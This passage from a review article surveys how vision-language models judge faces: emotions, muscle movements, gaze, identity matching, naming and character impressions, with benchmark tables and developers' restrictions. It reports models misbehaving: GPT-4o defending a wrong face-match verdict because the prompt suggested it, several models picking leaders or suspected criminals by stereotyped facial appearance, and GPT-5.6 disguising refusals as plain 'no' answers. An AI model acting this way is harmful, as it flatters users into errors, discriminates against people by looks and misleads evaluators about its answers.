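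VLMs inherit the problem from the people who wrote their captions and labels. If captions usually describe a scowling person as angry, a model will learn that association whether or not scowling is a reliable sign of anger. The model may then predict very well what people will say about a face, a useful ability that EmoNet-Face-HQ and *Chehre* measure. Barrett's criticism applies when someone treats the prediction as a fact about what the person pictured feels.

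This mistake has had serious consequences even without AI. At the trial of Melissa Lucio, whom Texas sentenced to death in 2008, a Texas Ranger testified that her lowered head and averted gaze were signs of guilt. According to InternetUA, Barrett and colleagues gave the opinion that nobody can determine feelings or guilt from a face, and this helped stop her execution in 2022. An appeals court declined to overturn the judgment in 2026. Companies now use emotion recognition software in hiring and therapy, where a wrong inference could also do harm.

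Barrett and colleagues recommend testing the same varied data under both theories and including voice, words and context. For VLMs, such a test would also need to record what people said they felt at the time, not just what observers saw. If a model could predict those reports from faces alone, for new people in unfamiliar situations, this would be good evidence for characteristic expressions. If it succeeded only with the words and setting too, that would favour Barrett's view.

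## Muscle movements, gaze and fine facial detail

Many models get physical details of a face wrong, such as whether the eyebrows are lowered, even when their emotion labels are reasonable. This suggests that they don't read expressions as a careful observer does. Such details are much closer to fact than whether a face looks angry, which is a matter of interpretation.

### The Facial Action Coding System

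Ekman and Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System in 1978. A coder records which action units are present and can grade the strength of each from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). In action unit 12, a muscle in the cheek pulls the corners of the lips up and back. In action unit 6, the ring of muscle around the eye lifts the cheek and often wrinkles the skin beside the eye. Action unit 4 lowers the eyebrows and draws them together.

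The woman at the retirement party shows 6 + 12, the combination usually linked to a happy smile. People often read 12 without 6 as a polite smile. The distinction isn't fully reliable, because some people can raise their cheeks on purpose, and a broad grin pushes the cheeks up too.

In these codes, unit 4 and unit 20 (the sideways stretch of the lips) usually distinguish fear from surprise. A model that misses both could easily mistake a frightened face for a surprised one.

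### Detecting action units

*GPT as Psychologist?* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of GPT-4V on DISFA, a set of video frames with coded action units. It reported an average F1 score of 67.3 out of 100 over eight units, compared with 65.5 for the best of 12 specialist systems, and concluded that GPT-4V was highly accurate at recognising action units.

The scoring makes that conclusion doubtful. A detection counted as successful if the reply contained the unit's code, such as "AU4", so a reply that AU4 was absent would also have counted. The description of the test doesn't give the number of images. The paper's introduction calls GPT-4V precise at detecting micro-expressions, but the section on them reports that it didn't answer the test samples satisfactorily.

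Later results are lower. *Facial-R1* (2025) compared systems trained to detect action units with general-purpose VLMs that had no such training. The table gives their F1 scores on four datasets.

| Model | DISFA | BP4D | RAF-AU | FABA-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 59.5 | 51.2 | 47.2 |
| InternVL | 41.3 | 30.7 | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| LLaVA-Next | 23.7 | 21.4 | 18.8 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.1 | 16.9 | 20.7 | 26.3 |
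| Facial-R1, trained for the task | 73.1 | 67.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |

GPT-4o clearly detects some movements. The two weakest models may detect hardly any, since a program that ignores the picture can still get an F1 above zero. If a unit appears in a fifth of the images, always answering "present" gives a precision of 20% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 33.

*FEALLM* reports even weaker results for five open VLMs. They labelled between 43 and 57 per cent of expressions correctly on its test images, but their average F1 for action units ranged from 0.9 to 18.5. The best of them, InternVL2-8B, scored 51 for raised lip corners and 48 for raised cheeks, but zero for all three eyebrow units.

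Vocabulary may explain part of this failure. The models had to describe the action units, and software then searched their replies for those units. A model that wrote "her eyebrows are raised" might have received no credit if the software was looking for a code or an official name. It would be fairer to ask about each movement in ordinary words.

Training helps a lot, but some movements remain hard to detect. After training, FEALLM scored 88 for both lowered eyebrows and parted lips, but only 7 for tightened lips. Specialist detectors have similar gaps. *Multimodal Representation Learning Techniques for Comprehensive Facial State Analysis* (Zheng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing systems and two versions of its own on frames from Aff-Wild2, the dataset that also supplied FEALLM's images. All five scored at least 84 for parted lips, and none scored above 19 for raised outer eyebrows.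 Rare movements tend to get lower F1 scores, so these differences don't depend only on how visible each movement is.

### Scores across many facial tasks

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 VLMs on 5,000 multiple-choice questions covering 14 tasks. The images came from 25 public datasets, and 58 per cent of the questions involved more than one image. Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right.

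The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 57.9 per cent overall, compared with 70.3 for people and 84.5 for specialist vision systems. The table shows scores for a strong open model and GPT-4o on ten of the tasks, leaving out those on recognising individuals and choosing software tools.

| Task | InternVL2-76B, % | GPT-4o, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 90.2 | 70.2 |
| Regions of the face | 74.5 | 80.8 |
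| Expression | 66.3 | 59.3 |
| Race | 65.6 | 30.0 |
| Attributes | 57.8 | 65.3 |
| Age | 52.8 | 40.6 |
| Fake faces presented to a camera | 42.3 | 47.8 |
| Head pose | 34.3 | 37.8 |
| Deepfakes | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| Counting faces in a crowd | 28.0 | 26.7 |

Counting faces and detecting deepfakes were the hardest tasks. Both models scored close to chance on them, and only somewhat better on head pose. GPT-4o also scored low on race, age and gender, but it often declined to answer those questions, and Narayan and colleagues counted that as an error.

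The choice of wrong answers affected the scores considerably. LLaVA-OneVision got 88 per cent of age questions right when the wrong answers were chosen at random, but 53 per cent when they were close to the correct age range. The researchers also asked three smaller models to reason step by step, which lowered their overall scores by between 4 and 12 points.

*FaceBench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests finer detail, with 49,919 questions covering 211 attributes, from the shape of the eyebrows to the type of earring. For the most detailed attributes, five volunteers answered each question about a photograph, and a majority vote usually decided the correct answer. The table shows some of the scores out of 100.

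| Attribute | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Emotion | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Glasses | 81.6 | 74.5 |
| Head pose | 79.6 | 71.4 |
| Action units | 67.7 | 64.4 |
| Lips | 59.8 | 52.5 |
| Ears | 57.0 | 35.8 |
| Forehead | 48.1 | 63.1 |
| Neck | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Background | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The scores for background are probably so low because free answers were scored by comparing their wording with a reference text. The neck, ears and forehead were harder than the eyes or nose. Models generally did better on accessories than on the face itself.

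People scored higher than GPT-4o on appearance (67.5 to 60.7) and accessories (76.0 to 68.2). This comparison is weak, because 11 people answered questions about only ten photographs, while the models were tested on the whole set. The human scores also show how uncertain some of the "correct" answers are. If people match the majority on only two-thirds of questions about appearance, we can't expect a model to match it on nearly all of them.

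*FaceBench* also helps explain GPT-4o's strange result on FERBench. In *FaceBench*, GPT-4o scored 82.7 for emotion on 3,068 photographs from RAF-DB, a dataset on which it had scored 22.9 per cent in FERBench. *Facial-R1* gives 62.7 per cent for GPT-4o on RAF-DB. GPT-5 had scored 23.1 per cent in FERBench but reached 74.1 per cent when Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested it in *TAG*. The photographs evidently contained enough information for both models, so the fault was very likely in FERBench's prompt or software. However, GPT-4o's two higher scores still differ by 20 points, which shows how much the set-up matters.

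### Where a person is looking

Gaze is a good test of fine detail because researchers can know the right answer. For *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), Zhang, Feng and colleagues took 1,360 photographs of a man at a table looking at one of two, three or four objects. They asked each model which object he was looking at, using 16 versions of the prompt. A later revision of the study includes GPT-5.2.

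The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the man could turn his head as he liked. GazeLLE is a specialist gaze model.

| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| GazeLLE | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 59 | 39 | 28 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

The human scores come from an earlier set of 900 photographs, which the researchers describe as about equally difficult. They had also tested 111 VLMs on that set, and 94 did not beat guessing by a statistically significant margin.

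To find out why, Zhang and colleagues had the man keep his head still and move only his eyes from object to object. The models often gave the same answer even when his gaze changed. When there were at least three objects and his head and eyes pointed at different ones, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL chose the object his head faced more often than the one he was looking at. If the woman at the party faced the camera while glancing at a colleague, a model with this bias would probably report that she was looking at the camera.

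Low resolution doesn't explain the errors. People did well with pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, and GPT-5.2 did no better on a sample of 100 photographs when the researchers raised the resolution to 1,024 by 1,024. Training data are a more likely cause, since the head and eyes point the same way in most photographs. When the researchers trained GazeLLE on some of their own pictures, its accuracy when the head and eyes pointed in different directions rose from 16 to 34 per cent.

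The experiment is limited because its main set shows only one man and its prompts required the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.2 might have done better if allowed to examine the eyes first.

Models seem more capable on everyday scenes. In *VL4Gaze*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked them to choose among eight gaze directions, such as "left" or "down and to the right". On a sample of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 57.5 per cent of the time, Claude 4 Opus 48.8 and GPT-5 43.6, compared with 12.5 for random guessing. Gemini was off by 29 degrees on average and GPT-5 by 45, compared with 90 for random guessing. After training on the task, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL reached 85.2 per cent, with an average error of 8 degrees.

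These scores may overstate how well the models judge gaze from the eyes. In an ordinary photograph, a person holding a phone is probably looking at it, and the head usually points the same way. The pictures in *VL4Gaze* come from GazeFollow, a dataset on which GazeLLE matches people, yet GazeLLE did much worse than people in the experiment at the table. A model can therefore do well on everyday pictures and still fail when only the eyes show where someone is looking.

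GPT-4o scores 38 per cent on head pose in *FaceXBench* but 80 per cent in *FaceBench*. *FaceXBench* deliberately offers options that are close together, whereas *FaceBench* uses volunteers' descriptions as its answers. GPT-4o may be able to tell that a head is turned but not judge the angle well.

### Faces before and after botulinum toxin

Botulinum toxin, best known under the brand name Botox, temporarily relaxes facial muscles and smooths the wrinkles they cause. Doctors commonly inject it into the forehead, between the eyebrows and around the eyes. The muscles there raise the inner and outer eyebrows (action units 1 and 2), lower the eyebrows (4) and raise the cheeks (6). Treated faces therefore test whether a model detects small changes in areas that matter for expressions.

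*AI-Based Quantification of Botulinum Neurotoxin-Induced Facial Changes* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) showed four models 46 photographs one at a time, half taken before treatment and half after. A companion study, *Evaluation of Aesthetic Outcomes Following Botulinum Toxin Treatment* (Güler, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), presented 23 before-and-after pairs. Each model answered every question in five separate runs. Doctors decided which wrinkles were visible and which had improved.

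The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The baseline is the score of a program that always gives the commonest correct answer.

| Judgement | Baseline | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photo: treated or untreated | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| One photo: forehead wrinkles | 65.2 | 71.3 | 64.8 | 57.0 | 35.7 |
| One photo: wrinkles between eyebrows | 73.9 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 | 27.0 |
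| One photo: wrinkles around eyes | 78.3 | 60.0 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| Pair: which photo came later | 50.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pair: forehead improved | 65.2 | 74.8 | 60.9 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| Pair: area between eyebrows improved | 60.9 | 63.5 | 43.5 | 47.0 | 39.1 |
| Pair: area around eyes improved | 91.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 | 57.4 | 30.4 |

The baselines differ because the share of pairs that improved varies by facial area. The area around the eyes improved in only 2 of the 23 pairs, so a program that always answered "no improvement" would be right 21 times, or 91.3 per cent. Grok 4.1 matched the forehead baseline because it answered "improved" for every pair in every run, and the doctors agreed in 15 of the 23.

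A score below the baseline can still contain some information. GPT-5.4 Pro reported improvement around the eyes in 90 per cent of its answers about improved pairs, and correctly reported none in 54 per cent of its answers about the others. These average 72 per cent, compared with 50 for a program that always gives the same answer. But the 90 per cent figure is based on only two patients, so a few more could easily change it.

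All these samples are small, and the repeated runs add no new faces. Gemini's lead over the baseline for forehead wrinkles in single photographs is about three photographs out of 46. Even with a perfect score on 46 photographs, a model's true accuracy could be about 92 per cent.

Claude identified every treated face but did no better than the baseline on forehead wrinkles, so it may have relied on the overall look of the skin, or on differences in how the photographs were taken, since the lighting wasn't standardised. Güler and colleagues also couldn't rule out that similar pictures were in the models' training data. Both Claude and Gemini gave treated and untreated faces almost the same average age, so whatever they detected had little effect on their age estimates.

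Because the paired test identified the later photograph, the models may have been more likely to report improvement everywhere. They overestimated the number of improved areas in 63 to 95 per cent of their answers. The doctors also knew the order of the photographs when they set the correct answers, so expecting improvement could have influenced them too.

### A right label with a wrong description

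The open models tested for *FEALLM* often named the right expression while reporting almost none of the muscle movements. Conversely, a version of FEALLM trained only on descriptions of movements scored 58.7 for action units but labelled only 34.6 per cent of expressions correctly. Recognising movements and naming emotions seem to be partly separate skills, although a model trained on only one kind of answer may also struggle with the format of the other.

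Lin and colleagues measured how the two can come apart. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to explain its label while drawing up to three boxes around the relevant parts of the face. They then compared the boxes with regions where a separate program had detected active action units:

overlap = area shared by the two boxes / total area covered by either

Two boxes, each 40 pixels wide and 20 high, that are offset horizontally by 10 pixels share 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the overlap is 60 per cent.

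After learning from worked examples, the model labelled 89.0 per cent of RAF-DB photographs correctly, with an average overlap of 46.7 per cent. The researchers then rewarded it only for correct labels and the right format, much as UniFER-7B's developers had done. Accuracy rose to 90.2 per cent, but the overlap fell to 43.5 per cent, meaning the model had become slightly worse at locating the evidence for the emotion. When the researchers also rewarded overlap, accuracy reached 92.8 per cent and overlap 60.2 per cent.

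The fall in overlap is small, and the program that supplied the regions makes mistakes. A box could also get full credit for covering any active region, even if the text beside it described a different movement. Still, the result shows that rewarding correct labels doesn't necessarily improve the evidence a model gives for them. Learning to locate that evidence may also improve the labels, since accuracy on RAF-DB was two points lower when the researchers removed the boxes from the worked examples.

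## Identity, character judgements and what developers restrict

A user could ask a VLM whether the retirement photograph shows the same woman as a passport photo, what her name is, or whether she looks trustworthy. Two clear photographs are usually enough to tell whether they show the same person. Naming her also requires a record linking her face to a name. No photograph shows whether she is trustworthy, though people and models readily make that judgement. Developers have trained some models to decline all three questions, so a wrong or missing answer may reflect that training rather than what the model perceives.

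### Matching two photographs

A dedicated face-recognition system turns each face into a vector, as Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, explain. Developers train its network on large collections of labelled faces, so that photographs of one person get similar vectors and photographs of different people get dissimilar ones. The system then measures the similarity of two vectors, often as the cosine of the angle between them:

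similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

It reports a match if the result is above a threshold. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers each: (0.6, 0.8) for the woman's passport photo, (0.8, 0.6) for the party photograph and (−0.6, 0.8) for a picture of her colleague. The passport photo has a similarity of 0.96 with the party photograph and 0.28 with the colleague's picture, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for both. Real systems typically use vectors of several hundred numbers.

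The threshold also determines which mistakes are more common. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, where the system mistakes two people for the same person, and more false non-matches, where it mistakes two photographs of one person for photographs of different people.

A VLM has no such threshold unless a researcher adds one. The simplest test is to show it two faces and ask whether they are the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tests 27 open VLMs this way on standard benchmarks, each with 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the VLM with the highest average and for a dedicated system. Guessing would get 50%.

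| Benchmark | Photographs in each pair | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary web photographs | 93.28 | 99.83 |
| CFP-FF | Both from the front | 93.11 | 99.99 |
| CFP-FP | One from the front, one in profile | 86.93 | 98.27 |
| CPLFW | Different poses | 75.28 | 92.08 |
| CALFW | Different ages | 71.95 | 95.45 |
| AgeDB-30 | About 30 years apart | 66.03 | 98.28 |
| Average | | 81.10 | 97.31 |

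The VLM does fairly well on easy pairs and much worse when the person has aged. Nine of the 27 models averaged within one percentage point of 50 per cent, and larger models weren't always better. Qwen2.5-VL scored 76.60 with 7 billion parameters and 70.29 with 32 billion.

That comparison excluded commercial models because of dataset licences. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three small open models on another set of faces. Gemini judged 90.0 per cent of pairs correctly, while the open models scored between 69.5 and 75.8 per cent. Gemini's accuracy was lowest for Asian women, at 80.1 per cent, and reached 94.5 per cent for Black women and white men.

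Even 90 per cent is far too low for searching a large database. If a system compares one face with a million strangers, a false match rate of 0.01 per cent produces about 100 false matches. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) tested systems at that false match rate on photographs of 50,000 people. AdaFace, a dedicated face recognition system, recognised 99.29 per cent of the matching pairs, while the best general-purpose image encoder, from BLIP-2, recognised 50.21 per cent.

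The general-purpose encoders also depended more on what surrounds the face. When Sony and colleagues widened the crop on LFW from the face alone to the whole picture, one version of CLIP improved from 64.97 to 81.73 per cent, while AdaFace fell from 99.09 to 77.31. Hair, ears and shoulders evidently help a general encoder, but a match that depends on hair could fail if the person changes hairstyle.

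LLaVA-1.5's encoder captured a good deal about identity that did not reach the full model's answers. Using only the encoder's vectors, Sony and colleagues recognised 63.48 per cent of matching LFW pairs at the 0.01 per cent false match rate, which would be about 82 per cent correct on a test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. But when Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel asked the complete 7-billion-parameter model for a yes or no, it scored exactly 50.00 per cent on LFW and on the five other benchmarks, so it probably gave the same answer every time. LLaVA-1.5 was trained mainly on single images, so it may not have learned to compare two.

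Öztürk and colleagues had eight open VLMs rate from 0 to 100 how likely two faces were to be the same person, which gave them scores to apply a threshold to. They reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. FaceLLM, the face-trained VLM from earlier tests, had the lowest, at 5.13 per cent on the IJB-C benchmark and 29.46 per cent on RFW. The researchers attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the number of pictures. IJB-C supplies about 20 images or video frames for each side of a comparison and RFW fewer than four, and averaging over many pairs cancels out some of the errors. Results from comparing just two snapshots should therefore be closer to those on RFW.

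The groups that the models match least accurately also differ between benchmarks. On IJB-C, five of the eight models had their highest error rate for the group labelled Caucasian. On RFW, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found that Qwen2-VL-7B scored higher for Caucasian faces (76.68 per cent) than for African ones (60.40 per cent).

A user's wording can change what a model concludes about two faces. Sony and colleagues gave GPT-4o 200 LFW pairs, half of which AdaFace had judged incorrectly. When the prompt asked whether the two faces were the same person, GPT-4o got all 200 right. When the prompt instead stated AdaFace's verdict and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o got only 16 of the 100 misjudged pairs right and defended the wrong verdict on the other 84. The perfect score may overstate GPT-4o's ability to compare faces, because LFW consists largely of public figures whose pictures have been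 online for years, and GPT-4o may have known who they were. But the drop shows that a model can fluently explain why two faces match just because the user suggested that they do.

### Putting a name to a face

Without a caption or a search tool, a VLM can usually name only famous people. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. Specialised services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes can identify far more people.

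Even when a model correctly names a famous person, it may have taken the name from the rest of the photograph and hardly used the face. For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 132 well-known photographs and replaced a public figure's face in each with a synthetic one. They asked models whether each picture was authentic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the original figure in 74.2 per cent of its answers. When the researchers asked directly who was in the picture, Kimi-K2.6 named the original figure 72.7 per cent of the time.

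Bao and colleagues tested the face alone by cutting it out and asking each model "Is this [name]?", once with the original face and once with the replacement. A model passed a pair if it answered yes to the original and no to the replacement. Random answers would pass about a quarter of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed on 81 of 119 pairs, Kimi-K3 on 55 and Qwen3.6-27B on 47. Confirming a suggested name is easier than producing one, so these figures probably overstate how often the models could name the faces unaided.

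GPT-5.6 passed only 4 pairs because it answered no for 112 of the 119 genuine faces. Bao and colleagues interpret this as a refusal to identify people rather than a failure of perception. That is reasonable, since GPT-5.6 named the missing person in 38.6 per cent of the altered photographs when it was shown the whole scene. In 42.4 per cent, it said that it couldn't identify someone.

### Judging character

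People form an impression of a stranger's character from a brief look at the face, and they tend to agree about which faces look trustworthy or competent. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, tested whether VLMs share these impressions.

The faces were computer-generated. In earlier research, psychologists had asked people to rate many faces for a trait such as competence and used a statistical model to find which features of shape and texture went with high ratings. Those features define a direction along which software can change any face:

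new face = original face + k × trait direction

Here k is measured in standard deviations (SD), which describe how much faces typically vary along that direction. A positive k makes the face look more competent to most people, and a negative k makes it look less competent. For each trait, Lehr and colleagues took ten base faces and made three pairs of versions from each, one pair 2 SD apart, one 4 and one 6. They asked GPT-4o about each pair 20 times, alternating the order of the faces. Half the time they asked for the more competent face, and half the time for the less competent one.

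GPT-4o made the choice expected from human ratings in 87.83 per cent of the competence trials and 72.67 per cent of the trustworthiness trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The effect was weaker when the faces were more alike, and later models showed it more strongly on the most similar pairs.

| Model and question | All pairs, % | 6 SD apart | 4 SD apart | 2 SD apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
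| GPT-4o, trustworthiness | 72.67 | 97.00 | 68.00 | 53.00 |
| GPT-4o, competence | 87.83 | 98.00 | 95.50 | 70.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, competence | 89.00 | 92.50 | 96.00 | 78.50 |
| GPT-5, competence | 94.33 | 100.00 | 99.00 | 84.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, competence | 95.67 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 87.00 |

GPT-4o did no better than chance for trustworthiness on the most similar pairs. Lehr and colleagues didn't test the later models on trustworthiness, so the increase applies only to competence.

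These results measure how closely a model's judgements match human stereotypes about faces, not whether faces reveal character. The people in the pictures don't exist, so they have no character to judge, and the "expected" answer is only the one most human raters would give. Lehr and colleagues describe the human judgements themselves as having little to no basis in reality.

The stereotype also affected the models' advice. Lehr and colleagues asked which person should become president of a university, receive an investment in a startup or manage a retirement portfolio. GPT-4o chose the more competent-looking face in 75.19 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash in 87.04, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 89.41 and GPT-5 in 97.04. Faces that look competent to people also tend to look more masculine, so a model could favour men without mentioning gender. When asked which of two people was more likely to be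 a serial killer, human trafficker or fraudster, GPT-4o picked the less trustworthy-looking face in 68.70 per cent of trials. The researchers had removed questions that GPT-4o refused to answer, so this figure doesn't measure how often it would agree to make such accusations.

It is less certain that the models are more biased than people. Lehr and colleagues estimated from earlier ratings that people would make the expected competence choice about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o. But one model answering the same question 20 times isn't comparable to 20 people. If 63 of 100 people always preferred one face and the other 37 always preferred the other, the human figure would be 63 per cent. A model that always chose the majority's face would score 100 per cent, even though its preference would be no stronger than any one person's. The researchers accept that the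 model's more uniform answers may explain part of the difference.

The set-up also encouraged the models to use the face. They had no other information about the candidates, had to choose one, and the prompt told them to go on instinct if they were unsure. A recruiter's prompt would normally include a CV. Another experiment could attach the same CV to different faces to test whether a competent-looking face would still affect the decision. Until someone has done that, leaving photographs out of a hiring prompt is an easy precaution.

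### What developers restrict

When OpenAI released GPT-4V in September 2023, its system card said the model refused to name a person in a picture or say whether two pictures showed the same person. It also refused most questions about sensitive traits such as age and race. OpenAI also restricted "ungrounded inferences", meaning conclusions that the picture and text don't justify, such as someone's job or personality type, or which of two people is more dangerous.

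The same document describes a drawback of these rules. Blind and partially sighted people who tested the model through an app called Be My Eyes wanted to know what the people around them looked like, which a sighted person can see at a glance. OpenAI said it was designing a way to describe faces in the app without naming anyone. The company left open whether models should identify public figures or infer emotions, and called its rules at the time "fairly broad but imperfect".

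In 2024, OpenAI said that GPT-4o's safeguards built on GPT-4V's, and it again listed ungrounded inference among the risks it had evaluated. In April 2025, OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that it had trained both models to refuse to identify people from images or make ungrounded inferences. Both scored 1.00, the maximum, for correctly handling ordinary requests to identify someone. On requests designed to get around the rule, o3 scored 0.95 and o4-mini 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the older o1. These rules evidently don't stop a model from naming an expression, as o4-mini did in AIMultiple's test.

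OpenAI's models have become less consistent about faces than the first card suggests. In tests by Sony and colleagues, GPT-4o judged whether 200 pairs of pictures showed the same person, although that request is on the 2023 list of refusals. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both judged competence from a face, which looks very much like an ungrounded inference. But GPT-5.6 still declined to confirm the names of isolated faces in tests that Bao and colleagues published in September 2026.

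Anthropic took a similar approach to identity. The standing instructions it published in 2024 for Claude's chat app told the model to respond as if it were completely face blind. Claude could discuss a person the user had named, but not confirm that the picture showed that person. In later models, the instructions evidently didn't cover every judgement about a face, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out competent-looking candidates.

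Google's models have answered more often in tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed the names of many public figures from their faces alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all of Elobaid's questions about images, which covered age, gender, skin tone, country of origin and whether two faces matched. But most of these tests used the companies' developer interfaces, and the same model may refuse in a consumer app, which can add its own instructions.

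The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include a face or voice. According to its introductory text, this does not include detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, or a physical state, such as pain or tiredness. Software that reports raised lip corners is therefore not recognising emotion in this sense, but an employer who uses the report to infer how a worker feels would be.

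### How to count a refusal

A model that refuses to identify people could have almost any level of ability to recognise them. OpenAI reported that it could get GPT-4V to refuse more than 98 per cent of requests to identify people, and that it could "steer its accuracy rate to 0%". Training produced that score by changing the model's answers, so it does not show whether the network could still tell one face from another. Claude's instruction to act as if it were face blind makes sense only if it might otherwise recognise someone.

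Researchers nevertheless often count refusals as errors. Narayan and colleagues did so in *FaceXBench*, and Elobaid's scoring rule also counted them as errors, though no model refused any of the image questions. This scoring is a sensible measure of how useful a model is to someone who needs an answer, but a poor measure of perception.

Suppose two models get the same 100 questions about people's ages. Model A refuses 40 and gets 48 of the other 60 right. Model B answers all 100 and gets 60 right, 42 of them on questions that A answered.

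| Measure | Model A, % | Model B, % |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 40 | 0 |
| Correct, out of all 100 questions | 48 | 60 |
| Correct, out of the questions it answered | 80 | 60 |
| Correct, out of the 60 questions both answered | 80 | 70 |

B scores higher if refusals count as errors, but A scores much higher if they are excluded. Neither comparison is quite fair. B got only 18 of the 40 questions that A refused right, or 45 per cent, so those questions were probably harder, and excluding them probably raises A's score. On the questions both models answered, A leads by 10 points. If A had answered every question, it could have scored from 48 to 88 per cent, depending on how many of the 40 it got right.

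A study should therefore report the refusal rate alongside accuracy on the answered questions, and compare models on the questions they all answered. If the purpose is to choose a product, accuracy over all the questions is useful too.

None of this works if the software can't recognise a refusal. In Bao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 declined to identify faces by outputting "no" without indicating that this was a refusal, so a program would normally record it as an answer. Since "no" was correct for the replacement faces, scoring each question separately would have given GPT-5.6 about 50 per cent, the score expected of a model that couldn't tell the faces apart. Constant answers of "neutral" could hide a refusal in the same way, which was one early explanation for GPT-4o's results on FERBench.

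Researchers can check for hidden refusals by asking about the same faces in a way that doesn't trigger the rule, such as asking whether two cropped faces belong to the same person without mentioning a name. If the model matches the faces correctly but answers "no" to every name, it can distinguish the faces, and the "no" answers come either from the rule or from not having learned the names. With an open model, researchers can also compare the probability of "yes" for genuine and replacement faces, even when the printed answer is always "no".

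## Why a text-only model needs a perception module

The VLMs in the identity tests received the faces even when they declined to name them. A text-only model receives only text. Suppose two people type "I'm fine" to such a model, one smiling and the other crying. Both messages become the same tokens, so the model gives each possible answer the same probability for both people. Chatbots usually choose tokens partly at random, so the two replies may still differ, but the faces have no effect on them.

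If the two cases are equally likely, the model can't tell them apart better than half the time. Say it guesses "smiling" with probability q. It is then right about the smiling person with probability q and about the crying person with probability 1 − q, and the average is

(q + 1 − q) / 2 = 1/2

whatever q is. If 90 per cent of the people who type "I'm fine" are smiling, a model that always guesses "smiling" will be right 90 per cent of the time, but it will be wrong about every person who is crying.

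The same applies to a VLM when the user only types. GPT-6 Astra can process a photograph, but without a camera feed or an uploaded image it receives no more information about the user's face than a text-only model does.

A perception module can help by examining the face and passing its findings to the language model as text or numbers. A theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits how much it can help. Let F be the face, D the description that reaches the language model and A the model's answer. If the face can affect the answer only through the description, then

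I(F; A) ≤ I(F; D)

I(F; D), the mutual information between the face and the description, measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For two equally likely faces, a perfect description carries one bit and "I'm fine" carries none. If a module labels faces "smiling" or "crying" and is right 80 per cent of the time for each, its report carries 0.28 bits. A language model using only that report can tell the two people apart at most 80 per cent of the time.

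D has to include everything that reaches the model, so a typed emoji or a remark about crying counts as part of the description. The inequality sets only an upper limit, and a language model can easily do worse than the description allows.

### Knowledge about faces and clues in the wording

Text-only models learn a lot about faces in general. In *Xpress* (2025), a system for animating a robot's face, a language model takes an emotion and its intensity as input and describes how the parts of the face should move to show it. It can do this because people have often written about smiles and frowns.

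GPT-3.5 did something similar when *Describe Your Facial Expressions by Linking Image Encoders and Large Language Models* used it to write captions for training another model. In one example, the prompt listed a face's movements and gave its emotions as happiness and surprise. GPT-3.5 attributed the raised outer eyebrows to surprise, which is reasonable, but it also wrote that tightened lips suggested happiness. It had been told to link the movements to the two emotions and had no picture to check them against.

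A text-only model can also pick up clues to emotion from a user's wording. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) compared such clues with a face module. Twenty people each had two conversations with a humanoid robot and then reported what they had felt. GPT-4's analysis of their words matched these reports 45 per cent of the time, compared with 23.8 per cent for the face module.

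Neither score is impressive. People reported happiness after 14 of the 40 conversations, so a program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 35 per cent. The face module's score leaves out conversations after which people reported feelings the module had no label for, such as calmness and attention. That apparently left 21 conversations, and always answering "happiness" would have been right for 14 of them, or 67 per cent.

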